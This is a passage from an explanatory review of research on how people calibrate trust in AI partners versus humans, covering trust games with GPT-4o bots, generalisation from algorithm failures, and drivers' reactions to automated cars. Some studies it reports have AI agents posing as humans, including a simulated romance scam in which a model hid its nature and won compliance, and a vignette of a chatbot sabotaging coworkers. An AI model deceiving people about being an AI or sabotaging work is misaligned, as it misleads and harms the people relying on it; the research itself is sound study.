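A better test of the pooled estimate needs a population that mixes humans and AI. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with such a population, involving 975 people. A shorter conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, covers the first two experiments, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

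In each round of their game, a "selector" has 10 points and meets two "candidates". The selector sends both the same question, reads their replies, and then either gives the points to one candidate or keeps them. The game triples any points given, and the chosen candidate returns some of the 30. The selector gains if more than 10 points come back. Selectors meet a new pair each round, so they cannot build up a record of any individual.

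Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots had the rules but no instructions about strategy, and they could not learn between rounds. The first experiment compared 15 mixed groups with 15 all-human ones over nine rounds, and nobody told the participants that there might be bots.

The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. The bots were also easy to spot in principle, because their replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' only 48. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked the more profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Even in the second half of the game, the real selectors did so in only 63% of rounds. Overall they chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, and kept their points in the rest.

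Selectors also stated how many points they expected from each candidate before seeing the result. They expected 12.8 from the humans and 13.7 from the bots, a difference of 0.9 points, but the true difference was 7.7. They underestimated the bots by 5.4 points overall. Their error about the humans grew during the game. In the first round they expected 11.8 points and the humans returned 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7 and the humans returned 9.7, an overestimate of 4.0. In the all-human groups, selectors' expectations were on average within half a point of what candidates returned.

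In the boiler example, pooling did harm only when the threshold lay between the two kinds. Here the threshold was 10 points, and both kinds returned more than that on average, so investing in either kind was usually worthwhile. But selectors also had to choose between two candidates, and any gap between the kinds matters for that choice. A selector who chooses at random between a bot and a human gives up 3.9 points on average. Selectors in the mixed groups made the best available choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in the all-human groups. They still earned more than selectors in the all-human groups, because the bots they happened to choose returned so much.

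The human candidates benefited from the confusion. Selectors chose each of them about as often as in the all-human groups, even though the bots they competed with returned nearly eight points more. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that this competition made the humans more generous.

### Why expectations fell short of the average

Selectors hardly distinguished bots from humans, as the model predicts, but they also underestimated the overall return. With equal numbers of bots and humans, the mean return across both was 15.2 points, while selectors expected about 13.2 on average.

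Slow learning would explain much of the shortfall. Selectors began by expecting 11.8 points from the humans, close to what people return, and had only nine rounds to revise that expectation. If they closed about 9% of the remaining gap to 15.2 each round, their expectation would reach 13.7 in the last round and average 12.9 over the game. Their actual expectations for human candidates were 13.7 and 12.8. This is a rough check, since the 9% comes from the last-round figure and the humans' returns did not stay constant.

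Candidates' promises probably also kept expectations about the bots low. Many candidates promised to return a certain number of points. The bots kept their promises, but the humans tended to return less than they promised, especially in later rounds. Selectors learned to discount promises, and without labels they discounted the bots' promises too, because they judged the honesty of bots and humans together, as they did their generosity.

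Jiang and colleagues tested for pooling directly by fitting an extended version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It gives each selector one belief about humans and another about bots, and allows a surprise from one kind to change both. After a selector chooses a human, for example:

change in belief about humans = α_HH × surprise

change in belief about bots = α_HB × surprise

Two more rates, α_BB and α_BH, do the same after a selector chooses a bot. The cross-rates α_HB and α_BH would be zero if selectors learned about humans and bots separately, but they were not zero in the unlabelled groups. Selectors in those groups expected less of bots after a human disappointed them, and more of humans after a bot was generous.

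The pooled estimate with a fixed α, a simpler model with one belief and one learning rate, predicted expectations in unlabelled groups about as well as the full model. The full model did better only in groups where selectors could see who was a bot. Both models assume that selectors learned only from the candidate they chose, although the screen showed what both candidates had decided to return.

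### Marking each candidate

The second experiment ran for ten rounds, with 15 groups in each of two conditions. This time, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots. In one condition, selectors saw an icon beside each candidate showing whether it was a human or a bot.

Without the icons, selectors overestimated the humans by 1.7 points and underestimated the bots by 4.6. A general warning that bots might be present was not enough for them to tell the two apart.

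In the first two rounds, selectors who saw the icons chose humans 53% of the time and bots 36%, even though they expected slightly more points from the bots. In the second half of the game the preference reversed, and they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. Selectors with icons lost an average of 2.7 points per round compared with the best available choices, while selectors without icons lost 3.9.

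By the last round, selectors with icons expected 18.2 points from the bots and 13.4 from the humans. They still underestimated the bots by 1.8 points, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reduction in how much selectors overestimated the humans. Ten rounds may have been too few to remove these errors, since the learning rule would leave some error by then even if selectors never confused bots with humans.

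The third experiment extended the game to 18 rounds. This time, selectors without icons came to favour the bots. In the second half, they chose bots 50% of the time and humans 41% of the time. So pooling need not be permanent when the two kinds write and behave as differently as they did here. But the selectors without icons who turned away from humans mostly kept their points instead of investing in bots, and those whose expectations had been less accurate did so more often. With icons, selectors who turned away from humans invested in bots.

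The icons were useful partly because selectors could connect each result with a particular candidate. Labels are less useful when people see only the result for a whole group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that, under anonymous, aggregate feedback, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but partners' labels did not. Participants who saw only totals could not have learned how each kind of partner behaved, even with labels. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other, players cooperated and expected their partner to do the same in nearly half of the choices, whether the partner was labelled "human" or "AI".

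The direction of the errors in the partner game depends on how generous the bots were. The bots ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other models, and four of them returned more points than people did. But a company could just as easily instruct its agents to attract investments and return little. The gap r_A − r_H would then be negative, and people who could not tell AIs from humans would trust the AIs too much and the humans too little.

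### Taking an AI for a person

In the partner game, nobody recorded which candidates each selector took for bots, but Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, asked people what they thought their partner was. They gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to design advertisements for a think tank's report, working online with either another participant or a GPT-4o agent. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, and the researchers told it to pretend to be human. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X.

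When asked, 94.5% of the people who had worked with the agent recognised it as an AI, far more than in the short group chats. This figure includes people who chose the midpoint of the scale, so some may have been unsure. The remaining 56 disagreed that their partner was an AI, so they are the best evidence of what people do when they mistake an AI for a person.

| | Took the agent for a person (56) | Recognised the AI or were unsure (954) |
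|---|---|---|
| Share of the text work left to the agent | 52.6% | 59.5% |
| Share of the agent's text that they kept | 76.5% | 74.4% |
| Share of messages about the task | 53.6% | 56.2% |

People who took the agent for a person divided the writing almost equally, much as pairs of humans did. Those who recognised it as an AI left more of the writing to it. But with only 56 people in the first group, none of these differences is statistically significant, and the true difference in the share left to the agent could be from about −2 to 16 percentage points. Both groups kept about three-quarters of what the agent wrote.

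In a regression that controls for age and gender, Ju and Aral also found that people who recognised the agent sent about 16 more messages than those who did not, and that a larger share of their messages concerned the task. They conclude that recognising an AI strengthens people's tendency to direct it and hand work to it. They caution that people who are comfortable with AI may both recognise it more easily and delegate more readily.

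The mistake probably did these participants little harm. Among people working with the agent, those who left more of the writing to it produced text that independent judges rated somewhat higher. At that rate, the 7-point difference in the table corresponds to a rating difference of about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, and even this assumes that delegation caused the higher ratings.

The experiment also shows that an AI partner can be more reliable than a human one at some tasks and less reliable at others. Judges rated the text people produced with the agent 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, and the images 0.14 points lower. Someone who mistook the agent for a person, and expected it to perform like one, might therefore have relied on it too little for text and too much for images. Knowing that the partner was an AI would help only if the person also knew what this AI was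 good at.

Of the people with human partners, 43% thought their partner was an AI or were unsure. In the same regression, they sent about five fewer messages than people who correctly recognised a human. They also left about 2 percentage points more of the writing to their partner, but this difference was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

The pooled estimate matters most when people meet strangers and know nothing else about them. Once they have dealt with a partner for a while, they can judge that partner by its conduct. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated romance scam in which participants exchanged messages with one human and one language model instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. Participants trusted the model significantly more than the human and complied with its request significantly more often (46% of the time). Some briefly doubted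 that the model was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of these decided that it was. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of 22 participants could say which.

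## How one actor's failure changes trust in others

Customers who can tell which clerks are AIs can judge the reliability of AIs and humans separately. But many of the clerks they meet will be new to them, and they have to judge a new clerk partly by others of its kind. A customer who gets a wrong answer from one shop's AI may decide not to ask the next shop's AI at all. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the two AIs have in common.

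### Algorithmic transference

In 2016, Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate how many hours of home care disabled residents should get, and one woman's allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) gave 205 people a news article about the case. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

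Longoni and colleagues ran 13 such studies with 3,724 participants. They found that people generalise more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person, a pattern they call algorithmic transference. In a sample that matched the US population, the average rating was 4.81 for the algorithm story and 4.30 for the human story, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time. Across the main studies, the difference ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.65 standard deviations. People with a background in computing showed the same pattern, and it did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge.

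The proposed reason is that people think AIs are more alike than humans are. In one study, participants rated how similar either the algorithms or the people doing this work in different states were to each other. The average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, and these ratings statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failure. But participants gave the ratings after predicting the second failure, and making that prediction may have made the algorithms seem more alike.

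A study with 403 participants gives better evidence because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Participants who did not read this rated the second algorithm 0.89 points more likely to fail than the second person. Among those who did, the gap was 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant.

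This result also helps address a weakness in the other studies. None of them included a group that had not read about a failure, so higher ratings for the second algorithm could mean that people already thought algorithms were bad at this work. If so, a note about contractors should have made little difference.

Participants were also less worried about a second algorithm if it only assisted a person who made the final decision (4.30) than if it decided alone (5.39). They may still have generalized just as much from the first failure, because they could reasonably expect the person to catch some errors.

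The effect can keep people away from services they need. Parents who read about a failed algorithm said they were less likely to apply for family benefits if their own state used one. They averaged 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, compared with 2.93 for parents who read about a person's failure. If a state's system is sound, avoiding it is under-reliance.

### How much carry-over is justified

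People who learn that Arkansas's algorithm failed have some reason to expect less of Kentucky's. Suppose people expected such algorithms to be right 80% of the time on average, but were unsure of that average, with a standard deviation σ of 6 percentage points. Individual algorithms vary around the average with a standard deviation τ. People then learn that Arkansas's algorithm is right only 60% of the time.

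The 20-point disappointment could mean that all such algorithms are worse than they thought, or only that Arkansas has a poor one. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the share of the disappointment that they should carry over to Kentucky's algorithm:

share = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

| Variation within the kind (τ) | Share to carry over | Expected reliability of Kentucky's algorithm |
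|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical copies) | 1.0 | 60% |
| 3 points | 0.8 | 64% |
| 6 points | 0.5 | 70% |
| 12 points | 0.2 | 76% |

Someone who needs a reliability of 75% should stop relying on Kentucky's algorithm if the share is more than a quarter.

The right share for people may be much smaller. Adults have dealt with clerks all their lives, so they know the average well and know that clerks vary a lot. If σ is 2 points and τ is 12, they should carry over less than 3% of the disappointment and expect the next clerk to be right about 79.5% of the time. Carrying over more between AIs than between people is therefore not a bias in itself.

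Carry-over should also shrink as people learn about the second actor directly. When τ is 6, the results of about 40 decisions by Kentucky's algorithm should have as much weight as the 70% that people inferred from Arkansas's algorithm.

Carry-over is a bias if people carry over more or less than the evidence warrants. To show this, researchers need measures of how far people's expectations of the second actor moved and how well one actor's record predicts the other's. Longoni and colleagues provide neither. They argue that government AI systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies build their own or buy them from various contractors, but they leave open whether seeing AIs as alike is a cognitive bias. When participants read that the algorithms varied, they carried over less, as they should under Bayes' rule.

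### Copies and unrelated models

Two copies of the same model with the same settings and instructions are equally reliable, so a person should apply everything they learn about one to the other. The copies also tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions. If a second model has the same error rate but errs independently, both will be wrong on about 1% of questions. If the second model is a copy that gives the same answers, both will be wrong on the same 10%, so asking it for a second opinion adds nothing.

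Models from different companies share fewer faults, but their errors are not independent. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* reports on a comparison of more than 350 models, which found that when models failed, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker ones did. Models adapted from the same base model are also likely to inherit its defects. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes research on commercial models that looked for people whom every model misclassifies. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one company's hiring software may therefore have some reason to expect another company's software to make the same mistake.

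Users rarely know which of these cases applies. Two shops' assistants with different names may run on the same model, and one product name may cover several models, as with Claude Fable 5 and its fallback. People must therefore guess how similar two AIs are, and a wrong guess will lead them to apply too much or too little of what they learned from one AI's failure to the other, even if their reasoning is otherwise sound.

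### The AI double standard

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied how moral judgements carry over from one actor to others, and included the comparison that Longoni and colleagues lacked. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, disrupting its coworkers' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to act immorally, for instance by breaking the law.

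On a seven-point scale, the bad assistant raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The rise was larger for chatbots, but not significantly so (p = 0.07).

The second experiment used the same story about an assistant called Ezal, and its 684 participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. This time, one bad AI raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while one bad human hardly changed the rating of humans (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

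But Bayes' rule also predicts this difference. Participants already knew humanity well, so one dishonest human assistant gave them some evidence about assistants but almost none about people in general. They knew much less about AIs, so a single case could reasonably change their minds more. Even after reading about the bad AI, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

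Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a more uniform group than humans, but they did not test this. The second experiment also differed from the first in three ways: the assistant had a name, the groups were broader, and everyone rated both humans and AIs. It is unclear which of these changes stopped the carry-over between humans.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. In four experiments, people again generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors, apparently because they believed that AIs are inflexible and cannot learn from their errors. Someone who believes this has reason to expect a fault to last and to appear in other systems. The belief is often wrong about the systems people use, since a developer can correct a fault in every copy with one update. After such an update, people should stop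 generalising from that fault.

There is less evidence on whether a person's failure reduces trust in AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged human experts who worked with AI support. When the expert failed, participants trusted the expert less on all three measures, but their trust in the AI and in the team did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether trust in the expert fell more than trust in the AI, so the expert's failure could still have reduced trust in the AI somewhat.

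### Several aids treated as one

Human-factors researchers had studied how one machine's failure affects trust in others before chatbots became common. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated systems.

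Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested which of these strategies operators use. Their 36 participants monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) reported that people tended to treat a perfectly reliable aid and an unreliable one as a single unit. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes the effect as contagion, in which an unreliable aid reduces trust in the aids near it.

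These experiments come closer to showing a bias, because the researchers set the reliability of each aid and participants could watch both. But the tracking task kept participants busy, and a busy operator may save effort by keeping one estimate of reliability for both aids. A follow-up experiment removed that task and used more than two aids. Information about the aids and feedback on their performance helped participants do better overall, but system-wide trust persisted in almost every condition. Since participants in those conditions had the means to tell the aids apart, their carry-over is harder to explain as a reasonable guess. However, fighter pilots in a study described later kept their trust separate.

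### From one task to another

A general-purpose assistant raises a similar problem, because one system is more reliable at some tasks than others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

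Participants whose accuracy estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone who leaves the picture task expecting 85% accuracy would start trip planning with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who leaves the grammar task expecting 35%.

Biswas and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that any carry-over between tasks is irrational. But a system's performance on one task can be evidence of its general ability. By the formula above, a share of 0.3 is right if the spread in accuracy between tasks is about one and a half times the user's uncertainty about the system's average accuracy. The three accuracies have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so this share would suit a user whose uncertainty about the average was about 16 points, which seems plausible for someone new to the system.

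Some of the apparent carry-over may also reflect participants who are optimistic about AI in every task, although the statistical model partly allowed for this. The random task order provides stronger evidence of carry-over, because it meant that the AI's accuracy in the previous task varied by chance. That accuracy also predicted participants' starting estimate in the next task, but only when the model left out their beliefs at the end of the previous one.

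The experiment gives a clearer test of learning within a task. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer, which shows how firmly they held their starting estimate. Their estimates then moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given those stated beliefs, so the participants were biased by their own standard.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) provides better evidence of a bias in how people generalize from one task to another. Participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it. Uncertainty about a new system could justify the initial expectation, but the expectation should have weakened as the evidence accumulated.

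### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

People can also expect AIs to find the same tasks hard as humans do. A person's error on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than an error on a hard one. Suppose a strong student fails 1% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 10% and 80%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. If AIs find different problems hard, people who judge them this way will reach wrong conclusions.

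Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their model, a person estimates how difficult a task is for an AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1.

In one test with 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and the average person solved 67%. But the AI failed nearly as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard, so participants could infer almost nothing about which problems it would solve from how hard they were for humans.

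Participants used a problem's difficulty for people to predict whether an AI would solve it. When a problem was 10 points harder for people, they lowered their estimate of the AI's chance of success by 3.2 points, about half as much as they lowered their estimate for a person (6.5 points). They then saw whether the AI had solved a different problem. Failure reduced their estimates more if that problem was easy for people, and success raised them more if it was hard.

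Dreyfuss and Raux measured the AI's actual performance, which showed that these beliefs were wrong. The beliefs may still have been reasonable for people with no experience of the AI, who had to start from some assumption. The AI they tested dates from August 2023, and newer models will fail on different problems.

The same assumption can lead to over-reliance. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) describe people who see language models handle complex tasks and wrongly assume that the models will not make mistakes on basic ones.

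Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the error. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to a human or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. Using humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give 72% right answers overall, compared with 66% for using the AI throughout.

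At the end, participants chose whether a human or the AI would do a final batch of each type of problem. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it both batches and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% gave it both batches and 73% made the best choice. The humanlike presentation evidently made it harder to learn that the AI was better at one type of problem and worse at the other. But participants saw results only for the choices they made, so those who stopped using humans for easy problems learned nothing more about how well humans did on them.

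A field experiment found a similar reaction to errors that seem strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot called Dewey. The mistaken answers were about equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it doesn't help, but an answer about baby food would seem stranger. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the strange mistakes drove some parents away from a chatbot that could have helped them.

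Not every experiment finds that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. They were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

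Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily notice that the tool failed only on the simple ones. Parents who saw a few of Dewey's mistakes had no such pattern to learn from.

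## Driving among automated and human-driven cars

Drivers see another car for a few seconds and have to predict what gap it will leave, when it will brake and whether it will give way, usually without knowing its past mistakes. They have learned what to expect from years of driving among humans, so an automated car can surprise them even when it obeys every traffic law.

### Gaps, braking and giving way

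Fuest, Feierle and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways*, tested three examples of automated driving on a simulated German motorway. In a traffic jam, the automated car left at least five seconds to the vehicle ahead. Other drivers kept moving into the gap, so the automated car and the participant behind it had to slow down. After roadworks, the automated car stayed at 60 km/h because no sign had lifted the limit, while traffic in the other lanes sped up to 100 km/h. In the third example, it signalled a lane change but never made it because every gap was too small for its software. Participants said the car had behaved as they expected in about 76% of drives in the jam, 48% after the roadworks, and 26% when it signalled without changing lanes.

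Habits learned from human drivers can lead people to mispredict what the car in front will do in each scene. A driver who expects it to close the gap, or to speed up after the roadworks, may follow it too closely. A driver who sees its indicator may start accelerating into the space it seems about to leave.

A wrong prediction about braking is dangerous because it delays the driver's response. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed v when the front one brakes to a stop. To avoid hitting it, the driver behind needs a gap of at least

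gap = v × t + (v²/2) × (1/b − 1/a)

where t is that driver's reaction time, a is the deceleration of the front car and b that of the rear car. If both brake equally hard, the second term is zero, and the gap in seconds only has to match the reaction time. Imagine a driver following one second behind at 50 km/h, who reacts in 0.8 seconds when expecting the car in front to stop and in 1.5 seconds when not. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the prepared driver stops in time, but the surprised one hits the other car at about 33 km/h.

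An automated car could cause such a surprise by stopping for a pedestrian whom most human drivers would have driven past. Someone used to automated cars that brake promptly may make the opposite error and pull out just as close in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone.

### How safe the cars are

Waymo's driverless taxis have the best-documented record of any automated cars. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

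The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an outside estimate for an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

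Other drivers therefore have good reason to think that a Waymo is safer than the average car, but they cannot assume the same of other companies' vehicles. Only Waymo provided its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies.

The figures also count crashes per mile. A driver about to pull out in front of a Waymo needs to know how often Waymos fail to brake in that situation, and neither source counts those encounters. A low crash rate could partly reflect the wide margins that other drivers leave around Waymos.

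### Struck from behind

When automated cars were still rare, researchers noticed that other drivers repeatedly rear-ended them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 16 rear-end collisions, 14 actual and two simulated. In 15 of them, another vehicle struck the Waymo. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) suggests that drivers following an automated car may not react in time when it brakes suddenly.

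That explanation does not fit all the cases. In eight of Waymo's 14 actual collisions, the car had stopped or was slowing gradually for traffic or a signal, as a person would have. Most of those eight were bumps at less than 6 mph.

Some early findings are also easy to misread. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis which found that crashes were more often rear-end collisions when the software was driving. The analysis did not specify which car hit which. It also looked only at cars that had crashed, so it could not show whether automated cars had more rear-end collisions per mile.

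Waymo's current figures show 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. These collisions still make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes, at 88 of roughly 183, or almost half, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The share is larger because the reduction relative to human drivers is greater for other types of crash. For example, Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

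Waymo does not say in how many of the 88 front-to-rear crashes another vehicle hit the taxi, but the number can be roughly estimated. The human benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, and a two-car rear-end collision has one car that hits and one that is hit, so about 85 of the 169 front-to-rear involvements expected of human drivers would be cars hit from behind. If the 2020 pattern still holds and the other vehicle hits the Waymo in 15 cases out of 16, other drivers have hit Waymos from behind in about 83 of the 88. On that assumption, people run into the back of Waymos about as often as they run into the back of human-driven cars, and nearly all of Waymo's advantage in these crashes comes from rarely hitting the car ahead.

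An ordinary rate does not rule out mistaken expectations. Waymos might brake at unexpected moments more often than people do, but also more smoothly, and the two effects could cancel out. An empty taxi also has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the count. In crashes that set off an airbag, where empty taxis affect the count less, the same calculation gives about 32 Waymos hit from behind against 28 or 29 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

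Tailgating and distraction cause rear-end crashes whether the car in front is automated or human-driven. To show that the following driver's expectations caused a crash, researchers would therefore need to know how closely that driver was following, how long they took to react, and whether a person driving the front car would have braked at the same moment.

### Marked, unmarked and wrongly marked cars

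Experiments can change a car's appearance while keeping its behaviour constant. In TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), 60 people in a simulator crossed a stream of traffic in which either 20% or 80% of the cars had the roof sensors of an automated vehicle. All the cars drove identically. Participants accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when 20% of the cars had sensors and 4.42 seconds when 80% did. At the traffic's speed of 20 mph, the difference is less than two metres.

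Within each stream, participants accepted similar gaps in front of automated and human-driven cars. A pooled estimate would produce this pattern, because people would trust all the traffic more as the share of automated cars rose, rather than trusting particular cars more. Most participants found the automated cars easy to identify, so if they pooled, they did so by choice or habit. But the difference between streams only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

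Fuest and colleagues tested a more conspicuous marking, a cyan light strip in the automated car's rear window. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 38. Each participant encountered the three motorway scenes with and without the strip. It made no significant difference to how appropriate or disturbing people found the car's driving, how soon they changed lanes, or how closely they followed. The comparison of lane-change times was weak because only 9 people in one scene and 11 in another changed lanes both with and without the strip. Participants also encountered each scene only twice, which gave them little chance to learn what the strip meant.

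Fuest and colleagues suggest that the car's driving may have revealed that it was automated. Stange, Kühn and Vollrath tested this idea with 51 drivers in a motorway simulator (*Human driver reaction to L3 vehicles in mixed traffic*). Some cars were labelled correctly, some incorrectly and some not at all. The automated cars kept at least 1.8 seconds from other vehicles and had slowed to the new limit by the time they reached a speed sign. The simulated human drivers cut in with gaps of about a second and were still speeding 125 metres past the sign. Participants recognised the automated cars by this behaviour, although the labels also affected their judgements. They felt equally safe with both kinds of car.

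The result shows that people share the researchers' idea of how software drives. They might still be unable to pick out a real automated car, because human drivers also keep their distance and obey speed limits, and a company can program its cars to drive less cautiously.

*Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025) reports the junction results from a larger experiment, the simulator study with yellow automated cars, which varied both the cars' appearance and their driving style. Of 114 participants, 95 provided usable data. Before each set of junctions, they drove among automated cars that followed others at 3.5 seconds (defensive), at 1.5 seconds (assertive), or a mixture of both. At the junctions, the defensive and assertive cars drove alike, so any effect of driving style had to come from what people had learned on the way.

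The table shows the average critical gap, the smallest gap a driver will accept, estimated from the gaps people took and refused.

| Car approaching the junction | After defensive cars | After a mixture | After assertive cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, known to be automated | 6.15 s | 6.32 s | 6.86 s |
| Ordinary-looking, in traffic with yellow cars | 6.66 s | 6.76 s | 6.69 s |
| Ordinary-looking, with no automated cars marked | 6.53 s | 6.48 s | 6.31 s |

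When drivers could recognise the automated cars, they wanted a gap 0.7 seconds longer in front of them after meeting the assertive version, or about 16 metres at 80 km/h. They did not do the same for ordinary-looking cars in the same traffic, for which the three groups hardly differed. The marking evidently helped drivers associate their experience with the right kind of car.

When nothing was marked, the effect was reversed, and people who had driven among assertive cars accepted slightly smaller gaps. Reddy suggests that drivers imitate the traffic around them when they cannot tell that some of it is automated. The difference without marking was barely significant and was one of 16 comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The evidence for the 0.7-second difference is stronger. Marking alone, without regard to driving style, had no significant effect on the gaps people accepted.

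### Good news, bad news and taking advantage

Drivers also form expectations from what others tell them. In the Dutch field test with the disguised Prius, the nine men who read the favourable note then accepted smaller gaps at the junction. Eight others read that the car could not always fully detect its surroundings, which sometimes led to unsafe situations. (One man received no note because of a technical problem.)

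After reading the good news, the men also pulled back in closer to the "self-driving" car when overtaking, about 1.3 seconds ahead of it instead of 1.7. At the Prius's speed of 40 km/h, this shortened the gap from about 19 metres to 14. The bad news did not change the gaps at the junction or after overtaking. Reported trust rose slightly after the good news, from 7.9 to 8.4, and did not change significantly after the bad news.

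Practice may explain part of the change, since the men who received a note read it only before their last three runs with the "self-driving" car. Men who slowed down behind the Prius before passing it were already cutting in closer with each encounter. But the group that read the bad news practiced just as much, and its gaps did not shrink significantly.

Participants said they ignored the warning because someone in the driver's seat could take over, and because the road was clear, dry and almost empty, so there was little for the sensors to miss. A warning might have more effect if the seat were empty or the street crowded. Still, a company that advertises its cars' quick reactions may lead other drivers to leave them less room, and a later notice about the cars' limits may not undo this.

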